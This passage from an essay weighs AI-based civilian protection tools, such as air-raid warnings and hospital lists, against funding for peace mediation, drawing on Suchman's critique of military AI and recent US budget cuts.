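In her essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Suchman accepts that military forces have valid reasons to exist, but rejects the belief that the right technology will pick out the important signals in the confusion of battle. She wants governments to move resources from AI for warfare to de-escalation, negotiated settlements "that offer true security for all" and, eventually, demilitarisation.

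A settlement protects people who appear in no database, which no warning system can do. In a hypothetical war that kills 50 civilians a day, a notification system prevents 20 deaths a year. Ending the war 40 days sooner would prevent 2,000 deaths, so spending the same money on mediation would do as much good if it had a 1 in 100 chance of achieving that. Mediation could therefore be the better use of the money even if it nearly always failed. But nobody can say in advance whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and a bad settlement can leave civilians under a government that continues to kill them.

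The reply is that people in wars already under way can't wait for a settlement. Devitt and colleagues take this approach by treating new military technology as a given, although they cite Suchman and call questioning it important. A doctor in Taiz with planes overhead gets more help from a phone number that somebody answers than from a peace conference next spring.

Protective technology and peacemaking compete less than this exchange suggests. Suchman mainly criticises the billions that governments spend on AI for fighting, and air-raid warnings and lists of hospitals take little of that money. The recent American cuts closed the agency that was building HSIS, but they didn't move money to peacemaking. They also threatened the bureau that worked on stabilising conflicts, while Maven gained a formal place in the defence budget.
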